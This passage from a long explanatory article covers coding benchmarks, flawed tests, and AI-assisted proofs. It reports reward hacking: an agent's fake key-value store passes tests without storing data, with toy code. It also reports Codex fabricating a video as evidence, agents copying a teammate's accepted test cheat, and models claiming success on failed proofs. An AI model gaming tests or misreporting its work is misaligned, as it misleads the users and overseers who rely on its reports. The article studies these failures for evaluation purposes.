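GPT-4 solved 20 fewer problems on the larger suite, so roughly one in seven of its programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. The ranking of the models also changed. On the original tests, ChatGPT did at least as well as the two CodeLlama models, which are smaller and free to download, but it did worse than both on the larger suite.

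The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per problem and still lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%. The most useful tests were those that had already caught wrong programs from other models. Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, meaning how much of the code it runs, but a suite chosen for coverage alone lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%. A test can run a faulty line without using an input that exposes the fault.

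The researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, 11% of the total. One was supposed to decide whether a date is valid, and included a line much like this one:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so the line rejects any day after the 30th. The reference solution therefore treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date, and none of the original tests included a valid date on the 31st. A test is reliable only if its expected result is correct, and that result comes from a person or another program.

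### SWE-bench and the project's own tests

HumanEval's problems were a few lines long. SWE-bench, released in 2023, used real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the project's developers wrote and the model isn't shown. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the model's change resolves the issue. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model's change has broken something else.

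In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed fair. These became SWE-bench Verified, the standard measure of coding ability for about two years. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned. For example, one set of tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't give that name, so a correct fix that calls the function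 something else fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the issue didn't describe. For example, the original change to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

Eighty-two of the 500 tasks are flawed. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

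However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't specified in the issue, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes. The projects are public, and all the models OpenAI tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one task, reproduced the official fix down to the line numbers. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or from recalling more of the solutions.

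OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. The company retracted its recommendation. Many of the faults had been seen before, but this time the auditors also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI agents helping with the audit chose it in 4.1%. Epoch AI now labels its page on SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

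The developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, after long discussions with each other. They never meant the tests to tell every right solution from every wrong one, so none of this means the tests were bad. A theorem in Lean contains everything that a proof has to establish, whereas an issue and its tests leave out much of what the people involved knew they wanted.

### What maintainers would merge

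An open-source project's maintainers know what it needs and decide which changes to merge into the main version. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to judge changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Decoder reported that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 of these changes. Because reviewers don't always agree, even about good work, METR mixed in human-written changes known to be good and used the maintainers' decisions on them as a baseline.

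Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for this noise. Some rejections were about style, but The Decoder notes that many were for functional errors, where the agent had not fixed the underlying problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again, and the agents could not. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. METR concludes only that people who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without human feedback.

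Maintainers look for things that tests rarely cover. If an agent copies an existing function instead of calling it, the program behaves the same and passes the same tests, but the next person to fix a bug in that function has to find both copies. Security is even harder to test, because an attacker looks for inputs that the developer didn't think of. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user types as a name, it will work for every ordinary name in the test suite, but someone who types part of a command instead may be able to read the whole database.

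Passing tests is also a poor guide to how much time a model saves. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, though they had expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%.

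That result is out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In its February 2026 update, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, although neither difference was statistically significant. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to join the study and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR thought the true time saving was probably larger than it had measured, and that it needed a different kind of experiment.

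### Passing the tests without doing the task

A wrong program can pass its tests by luck, like the function that returned a set. It can also pass because an agent kept running the tests, reading the failures and revising the program until it passed. Sometimes the easiest way to pass the tests isn't what the user intended. Passing a check without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

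*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports a case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described at the AI Conference in autumn 2026. A coding agent had made a key-value store about six times faster. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. The agent's version passed all its tests, but it no longer stored anything. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when it was needed.

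A toy version takes only a few lines:

```python
class Store:
    def put(self, key, value):
        pass

    def get(self, key):
        return f"value-{key}"
```

The `put` function should save a value, and here it does nothing. The `get` function makes up an answer from the key. Now suppose the test suite is this:

```python
store = Store()
for key in range(1000):
    store.put(key, f"value-{key}")
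    assert store.get(key) == f"value-{key}"
```

The `assert` line stops with an error if the two sides differ. They never do, so the store quickly passes a thousand tests. It would fail the first test that saved a random value. It would also be impossible to prove that the store meets a specification requiring `get` to return the value the user last saved under that key, because the program ignores the value.

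Lorica uses two terms from Stoica and his colleagues to explain what went wrong. A requirement gap is something people want that the written requirements leave out. Here, nobody had written that the database must store the values users give it. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model). Real users save values that nobody can predict. Closing one gap would not necessarily close the other. If the team had written down the missing requirement but kept the same benchmark, the fake store would still have passed. If the benchmark had used random values but nothing required data to survive a power cut, an agent could have passed by keeping everything in temporary memory.

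Evidence that an agent produces about its own work also needs checking. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, the video turned out to be fabricated. The agent had recorded it in an artificial browser set up to make the bug appear. The next change the agent named was the right one, and Luu thought using the agent had still saved a lot of time.

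Cheating can spread when agents work together. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Mawer got a different result after planting a test hack, marked as approved, in a code repository and running Anthropic's Claude Code on the repository 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Zero in 200 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5% for this one agent and repository. Mawer thinks the results differ because cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. That fits the experiments, since the agents in the preprint saw a teammate's cheat accepted, while Claude Code only came across existing code. But Mawer's explanation came after the results, and the experiments differ in other ways too.

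A team that relies on tests should expect some of its agents to write incorrect programs that pass them. As with any checker that accepts wrong answers, more attempts make such a program more likely to turn up, and training against the tests can teach the model to write more programs like it.

### Logic bugs

A machine can easily detect crashes and reads of memory that doesn't belong to the program, because these are faults whatever the program is for. Security researchers find such faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Logic bugs are harder to detect automatically because the program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules, for example by returning an image with a few wrong pixels. These rules, or invariants, are often unwritten, and a tool can't check a rule it hasn't been given.

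Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested whether models could fill this gap. The researchers took 21 logic bugs found between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in an image library, and four in two compression programs. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix, and the model submitted inputs meant to trigger the bug. An input counted if the program gave different results on it before and after the fix. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the model had three runs at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run.

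The team compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about what might be wrong and tests them. The second method is to attempt an informal proof, in prose, that the code is correct, since a step that won't go through points to a possible bug. The third is fuzzing with help from the model. The last is symbolic execution, in which a tool treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each path. The researchers tried every method twice, once with only the code and once with the broken rule supplied as well:

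| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Given the rule, the model found nearly all the bugs by reading and reasoning. Without the rule, it missed about half of them or more. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the program was supposed to do. The older automatic methods did badly even with the rule. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

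Pogorelec points out a weakness in the test. The researchers assumed that an input that triggered a bug came from correct reasoning about the rule, but with 1,000 inputs per run, some could have been lucky. Luck doesn't explain the previously undisclosed flaws the team found in a separate round, which were in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (an open design for a security chip) and the part of Linux that decides whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run inside the operating system. The Rust compiler and this part of Linux are themselves checkers, meant to reject faulty programs.

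Newer models also find many more of the bugs. With code review and no rule supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

### The case for fast feedback

Tests are still useful for building software. Nearly all working software got that way through compiling, testing and running, and an agent can repeat these steps in seconds. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the language's rules and reports the line with the error. A type checker finds places where the code treats a number as text. In a language with strict types, it covers every input, as a proof does, but only for modest properties like this one. Then the tests run, and each failure gives the agent something specific to fix. Mathematicians who write in prose get no such help until somebody reads the argument.

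Models have improved a lot with this kind of feedback. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021, and two years later GPT-4 solved 76.2% even on EvalPlus's much harder tests. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. That rise is too large for the benchmark's faulty tasks to explain, since a faulty test usually makes a task harder to pass.

Tests can also come closer to a specification. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that violates it. For a sorting function, the rule could be that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, as in the Lean theorem `sort_correct`. The tool still only samples inputs, but nobody has to work out the expected result for each one, and a program can't pass by memorizing a few answers. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude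 and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads code, infers such rules and tests them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages, and the developers have fixed several of the bugs.

Companies have combined tests with other checks and been happy with the results. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes how Cockroach Labs, a database company, organized its coding agents like the staff of a teaching hospital. One agent sorts incoming problems, others plan and write the code, and others review it, with a review of the plan before any coding starts. In five months the agents processed over a million lines of code, and the company had to undo seven changes. In April they wrote more than ten thousand lines to add support for IBM's Db2 database between a Wednesday evening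 and a Friday afternoon. This is the company's own account, and a count of undone changes leaves out any bugs that nobody has noticed yet. Still, the company would probably have had to undo more changes if the agents were regularly producing databases that don't store data.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to the model. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the model did per instruction.

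## 2025 to early 2026: experts working from unchecked partial proofs

Mathematicians, too, got more out of models when they knew the subject well. In 2025 some of them began giving research problems to general-purpose chatbots and reading the replies themselves, without a proof checker. Many of the replies were wrong or incomplete, but a few led to new theorems.

### Two olympiads

At the start of 2025, models did well in contests that require only a numerical answer but poorly in those that require a proof. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote four solutions to each problem in ordinary prose, and experienced olympiad contestants graded each solution out of 7. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11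 averaged 2 points or less.

The graders often found that a model had checked a pattern on small numbers and asserted that it always held, or had called the crucial step trivial. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number was a solution but gave only 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single final answer. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. Models were also poor graders. QwQ's solutions received 23.8 points from o3-mini and 1.2 from the human graders.

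In July 2025, a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Google DeepMind announced the same month that its Gemini Deep Think had officially reached the gold-medal standard. Both models worked in prose, whereas AlphaProof had needed experts to translate the problems into Lean a year earlier. The scores from the two years don't give a rate of improvement, because the contests and the models were different. Still, a model that can write five complete olympiad solutions may be useful to a researcher.

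### A function for a quantum bound

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson got a key step of a proof from GPT-5. The proof concerns QMA, a class of problems that computer scientists describe with two characters, Merlin and Arthur. Merlin sends Arthur a quantum state as evidence that the answer to a question is yes, and Arthur examines it with a quantum computer. Arthur must accept at least one state with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and no state with probability above 1/3 if the answer is no.

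Nobody knows whether Arthur can always replace the 2/3 with exactly 1. Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen got extremely close in *QMA = QMA1 with an infinite counter* (2025), where the chance of error shrinks doubly exponentially, like 1/2^(2ʳ). Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method that treats Arthur's procedure as a black box can do better.

They studied a problem in which Arthur has a device that rotates things by an unknown angle θ. The answer is no if θ is π and yes if θ is at least some fixed distance u from π. A matrix E(θ) describes Arthur's procedure, and its largest eigenvalue is the highest acceptance probability Merlin can achieve. This eigenvalue must therefore stay within some small δ of 1 for all the yes angles and drop to 1/3 or less at π. They had to show that δ can't be too small.

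The entries of E(θ) are polynomials in sin θ and cos θ, and known theorems limit how abruptly such polynomials can change. The largest eigenvalue usually isn't one of these polynomials, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Aaronson relates in *The QMA Singularity* that GPT-5's first suggestion was confident and wrong. He explained why it was wrong, and after half an hour of similar exchanges the model suggested this function:

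Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N),

where λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of E(θ). If one of them is close to 1, its term is enormous. With two eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.2, for example, the sum is 1,001.25, and with 1/3 and 0.2 it is 2.75. The sum is also a ratio of polynomials in sin θ and cos θ, so a theorem about such ratios limits how fast it can fall.

Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check this without AI. They had supplied the question, the matrix and the reasons for rejecting the earlier suggestions. Aaronson thinks they would have found a suitable function themselves in a week or two.

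Phillip Harris, a reader of the post, then suggested something simpler: multiply the numbers 1 − λ together instead of adding up their reciprocals. The product is the determinant of I − E(θ), which is a polynomial rather than a ratio. Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen (2025), in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*, use it in the current version of the proof. At the yes angles one factor is at most δ and the others are at most 1, so the product is at most δ. At π every factor is at least 2/3, so the product is at least (2/3)ᴺ. If Arthur uses the device t times, the theorem on polynomials allows the product to grow by a factor of at most exp(16utN) in between. Therefore

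(2/3)ᴺ ≤ exp(16utN) × δ.

N is exponential in the length of Merlin's message, so δ can be doubly exponentially small but not, say, triply.

Other readers recognized GPT-5's function, and Sasho Nikolov pointed out that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used the same trick to control the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The function may well have come from the model's training data. This mattered little to Aaronson, because he hadn't thought of it and it worked.

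### Subtracting two energies

The month before, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 Pro improved a known bound in convex optimization within minutes. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the test was only meant to see whether the model could reproduce the main theorem of a recent paper. Ernest Ryu, an expert in the field, said an experienced researcher could have done the same in a few hours. In October, Ryu and Uijeong Jang used the same model on a problem that Ryu and several others had tried and failed to solve.

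The problem concerns a method that Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped (convex) function f. The method moves downhill in steps, carrying some momentum from each step to the next. Researchers had long known that the height f(x) approaches its minimum. But the bottom of the bowl may be flat, with many lowest points, and nobody had shown that the method always settles on one of them instead of drifting.

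Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, began with a version in continuous time, where the position X(t) follows the equation

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

For any lowest point z, with f* as the minimum height, they use a known energy function:

E(z) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖².

Earlier work had shown that this energy never increases. It can't be negative either, so it approaches a limit.

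Now suppose that X keeps coming back close to two lowest points, a and b. The new idea was to subtract E(b) from E(a), which cancels the terms for height and speed. If h stands for ‖X − a‖² − ‖X − b‖², what remains is

t h′ + 2h = E(a) − E(b).

The right side approaches a limit, so h approaches half that limit. But h is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever X is near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever X is near b. Since h has only one limit, a and b must be the same point, so X converges to a single point.

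GPT-5 Pro needed a lot of help to find the proof. About 80% of its arguments were incorrect, and Jang and Ryu discarded those. They also kept a list of established facts, decided when an approach was exhausted, and asked the model to develop any idea that looked new, even if it was partly wrong. The model helped rule out unproductive directions and eventually produced the final proof. It also adapted the proof to the original step-by-step method, which Jang and Ryu think they could have done themselves in a day or two.

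After the answer was public, James R. Lee found a single prompt that was enough for GPT-5 Pro to produce a proof. When Jang and Ryu used it, they got a proof they judged correct on the third try. The prompt included a hint to consider pairs of points that X might keep approaching. The proof in the chat log they print appears to have a gap, because it subtracts an integral from the energy and then treats the result as bounded below, which requires the integral to be finite. Existing techniques can't show that it is finite in this case, and Jang and Ryu conjecture that it may not be. Their own proof doesn't require the integral to be finite.

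Jang and Ryu report another error of this kind in an early version of the paper, which included partial results for the equation with a number between 1 and 3 in place of the 3. These results were a side issue, so they checked the model's argument less carefully. It looked like a plausible extension of the main proof, but a mistake invalidated it completely, and they withdrew the results.

### Claude's cycles

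In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had been working on for several weeks. It concerns a cube of m × m × m points with coordinates i, j and k, each running from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, each adding 1 to a different coordinate, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The problem is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for m from 4 to 16 by computer, but Knuth wanted a general rule.

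Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to write down its results after every program it ran. It found a rule in about an hour, on the 31st exploration. Simple formulas had failed, exhaustive search had been too slow, and one construction had come close but left conflicts at a few points. The 15th exploration sorted the points into layers according to s, the remainder when m divides i + j + k, so that every arrow leads from one layer to the next. A random search then found solutions for particular values of m. Going back to one of these, Claude found that the choice of arrow in each layer depended on only one coordinate. This led to a rule, which for the first tour is:

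- In layer 0, add 1 to i if j = m − 1, and otherwise to k.
- In layer m − 1, add 1 to k if i = 0, and otherwise to j.
- In all other layers, add 1 to k if i = m − 1, and otherwise to j.

Claude's program worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers confirmed it for every odd m up to 101. These results were good evidence, but a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40. Knuth supplied the proof that the program's construction works in general.

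The coordinate i changes only in layer 0, so the tour visits all its points with i = 0 in one stretch. During this stretch, each trip through the m layers adds 1 to k in layer 0 and again in layer m − 1, so k has gone up by 2 each time the tour returns to a layer. Because m is odd, repeatedly adding 2 takes k through all m values before it repeats. If m were even, k would reach only half of them. The tour therefore visits m different points in each of the m layers, which is every point with i = 0, before it moves on to i = 1. Similar arguments cover the rest.

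For odd m, a model had supplied the construction and a person had written the proof. Kim Morrison, from the Lean community, formalized that proof within days, and Knuth was glad because he had been "getting more errorprone lately". Claude got stuck on even m, but within about a week Ho Boon Suan had obtained a construction from GPT-5.3-Codex and then a 14-page proof from GPT-5.4 Pro. Knuth called the proof apparently flawless.

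### Wrong formulas and old solutions

Bubeck's report also prompted three mathematicians in Luxembourg to test GPT-5 in their own specialty. In *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025) started from a recent theorem about when certain random quantities approach the normal distribution, and asked the model how fast they approach it. GPT-5 chose the right tools and reached a mostly correct statement, but its formula for one covariance was wrong, which could have invalidated the whole proof. Asked to check the formula, it gave another wrong formula and a wrong explanation. It corrected itself only when the mathematicians pointed to the exact equation that was false.

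They next asked for a version involving Poisson processes, which model random counts. GPT-5 quickly noted that some terms no longer had to vanish, but it missed that a certain covariance is never negative. They asked whether anything in a paper they had supplied could show this. The reply was "short answer: no", but the result follows from equation (2.4) of that paper. Once they named the equation, GPT-5 used it correctly.

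The experiment produced new theorems, but Diez and colleagues thought they had lost time because they had to check everything and keep steering the model. They had asked for a complete proof, where any formula might be wrong, whereas Aaronson had needed a single function with properties he could verify quickly.

Sometimes the mathematics was right but people misdescribed where it came from. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) recounts that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website tracks the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed, replied that GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know about that already contained solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* explains that "open" on Bloom's site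 means he hasn't seen a solution. Weil deleted the post, according to Olson's *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025).

Finding ten overlooked papers is useful. Three months later, an AI system called Aristotle did solve an Erdős problem, number 728, for which nobody had found an earlier solution. Its proof was in Lean, so there was little doubt that it was correct, but it was hard to read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore presents the proof in prose, which its author wrote with a lot of help from ChatGPT and checked by hand.

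### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten questions from their own research, designed to rule out answers copied from old papers. They had proved each answer in about five pages but had not published the proofs, which they kept encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions. They also tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the questions. Of the models' proofs, only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

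Tamara Kolda's question 10 asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer was faster than her own method and contained an idea she had missed. She searched for the idea and found it in a paper that the model hadn't cited. She planned to borrow from the answer and give proper credit.

The failures are just as informative:

- On question 2, Paul Nelson wanted one function that works in every case. Some attempts gave a different function for each case, which is a much easier problem with a known solution. A proof checker would have rejected these as proofs of Nelson's statement.
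- On question 7, the proofs relied on a false lemma connecting fixed points with a quantity called the Lefschetz number. Shmuel Weinberger's counterexample is simply to slide the whole number line along. No point stays where it was, but the quantity is −1 instead of 0.
- On question 8, which was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, one proof assumed that the regions around the edges and the corners could be kept apart. They can't, because edges end at corners. Mohammed Abouzaid found the mistake after a careful reading and thought it repairable with long calculations.

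OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first thought that six of its proofs were probably right. It later withdrew the proof for question 2, leaving five. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer versions after hearing from experts, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called this "strictly against the rules", although the organizers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in this round. Nature reported that the organizers had not officially verified the outside results either. The staff's involvement makes it hard to know how much of the mathematics was the model's own.

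### What experts can use, and how they check it

The useful pieces in these cases were of five kinds, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Piece | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate object | Claude's rule for the tours | Run it for many values of m, then prove it for all of them |
| Lemma or step | The subtraction in Jang and Ryu's proof | Redo the algebra and try the step on simple cases |
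| Counterexample | A random variable that GPT-5 built for Diez and colleagues | Calculate the few numbers that matter |
| Reference | The papers on Erdős problems | Read the theorem and compare it with the problem |
| Failed route | The attempts at question 7 | Look for an example that defeats every argument of that type |

The counterexample has a fourth moment of 3, the same as the normal distribution, but its third moment is not zero, so it isn't normal. The reader can confirm this by calculation without knowing how GPT-5 found it. References are nearly as easy to check if the cited result doesn't exist. Some attempts at First Proof's question 5 cited lemmas that weren't in the paper they named, and one cited a paper that doesn't exist. A reference takes longer to check if the result is real but slightly different from the one needed.

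Failed approaches are the hardest to learn from, because one bad proof doesn't show that an approach is hopeless. On question 7, Weinberger pointed to a known construction that has every property the AI proofs used but for which their conclusion is false, so no proof using only those properties can succeed. Claude's 29th exploration similarly ruled out a family of constructions, and the search moved to others as a result.

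### When checking costs more than it saves

A wrong proof can help an expert, then, but reading it takes time. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts are right, that an expert needs time r to reject a wrong one, and that confirming a right one takes time c. The expert will on average go through 1/p − 1 wrong attempts before reaching a right one, so the total time is

(1/p − 1) × r + c.

Suppose p is 20%, roughly the share of correct arguments that Jang and Ryu reported, and c is two hours. If the expert can reject a wrong attempt in five minutes, the total is 2 hours and 20 minutes. If every error is so well hidden that rejection also takes two hours, the total is 10 hours. Both save time on a problem that would otherwise take two weeks, but 10 hours is too long for a problem the expert could solve alone in eight.

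This leaves out the ideas that an expert can salvage from wrong attempts, which were a large part of what Jang and Ryu gained. It also assumes that a correct attempt will eventually come. Sam Hopkins, commenting on Aaronson's post, described several exchanges that ended in arguments with hidden bugs. The bugs took a long time to find, and the work produced nothing useful.

Experts have ways to keep r small. Nikhil Srivastava, who wrote First Proof's question 4, could reject ChatGPT's strategy without checking every line. His inequality is about polynomials whose roots are all real, and it is false for polynomials in general. The attempt never used the fact that the roots were real, so it couldn't be right. Before Abouzaid found the gap in the proof for question 8, he knew there must be one, because the proof included no discussion of whether its local choices were compatible. A non-expert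 would have had to check line by line and might have accepted the proof.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, run in June. The AI proofs often treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest steps, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. An AI proof's length and polish are therefore poor signs of its quality, and it makes sense to read the hardest step first.

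Models can do some of the checking. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google agent that writes a proof in prose, checks it and corrects it in a loop. But one of Aletheia's proofs for question 7 contained a fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had trouble locating the error. Before testing whether their own checking agent could find it, the researchers cut half the text and stated an assumption that specialists take for granted.

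An expert who reads a model's output for their own project can stop whenever it no longer seems worthwhile. People who receive proofs from others are worse off, because senders can save time by leaving the checking to them. Scientific American described most of the outside submissions to First Proof as convincing nonsense that would take experts days to vet. In the June test, 30 referees graded 39 solutions to ten problems, with at least two referees for each solution, so they wrote at least 78 reports. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system, and one of these proofs used a new approach that impressed the referees.

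None of this shows the usual success rate, because people write papers about the conversations that worked. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on open conjectures drawn at random from a collection.

### Success without a proof checker

People checked the proofs in these cases. Aaronson, Jang and Ryu checked theirs by hand. Knuth did too, and the Lean version came after both the discovery and the proof. People also graded the solutions at the 2025 olympiads. A common explanation for AI's success in mathematics is that a proof checker can reject every wrong proof, while most software has nothing comparable. This explains a lot about AlphaProof, but it doesn't explain the results described here.

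Proof checkers may still have helped to train the models. We can't tell from these accounts, because none of them describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5. Petrov and colleagues describe a simpler automatic check, in which training rewards the right final answer whatever the reasoning. Such training could explain why models in early 2025 were excellent at numerical contests but poor at proofs, though it wouldn't explain the gold medals a few months later.

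In the successful cases, an expert could reject bad arguments quickly, and the final proof was short enough to read in full. The proof that X settles on one point takes about two pages, and the main calculation for the quantum bound takes about half a page. Jang and Ryu could throw away most of what the model wrote and still end up with a complete proof that they understood. An expert can't read a million-line program, or a formal proof of the same length, in this way.

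## January to August 2026: formal proof search and automatic translation into Lean

Nobody has to read a long formal proof once Lean's kernel has accepted it. By early 2026, general-purpose models wrote Lean well enough for researchers to take advantage of this. Some gave agents an open problem stated in Lean and let them search for a proof. Others had agents translate already proved mathematics, including whole textbooks, into Lean.

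### A loop around a Lean file

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's framework for agents of this kind. The user supplies a Lean file that states the problem, with `sorry` in place of the proof and markers around the parts the agent may change. The simplest agent, which they call basic, works as follows:

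1. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinks about the problem and edits the file.
2. Lean compiles the file. If this fails, the model receives the error message and edits again.
3. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment about what it has learned. The next session starts from that file and has no other memory of the earlier one.
4. Once no `sorry` is left, a separate program confirms that the theorem is still the original one and that the proof adds no forbidden axioms.

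Many copies of this loop run independently, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

The full-featured agent has two additions. It can send any gap in its proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Its ten copies also share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model compares seven at a time and ranks them. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the copies mostly continue from highly rated proofs.

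One example is Erdős problem 125. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …), and let B be the numbers that use only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question, open since 1996, was whether the share of numbers up to N that are the sum of a number in A and a number in B stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. The agent guessed that it doesn't and wrote a proof outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The model then broke that lemma into smaller ones, first finding a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are almost equal, then counting the sums at that scale. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all the pieces.

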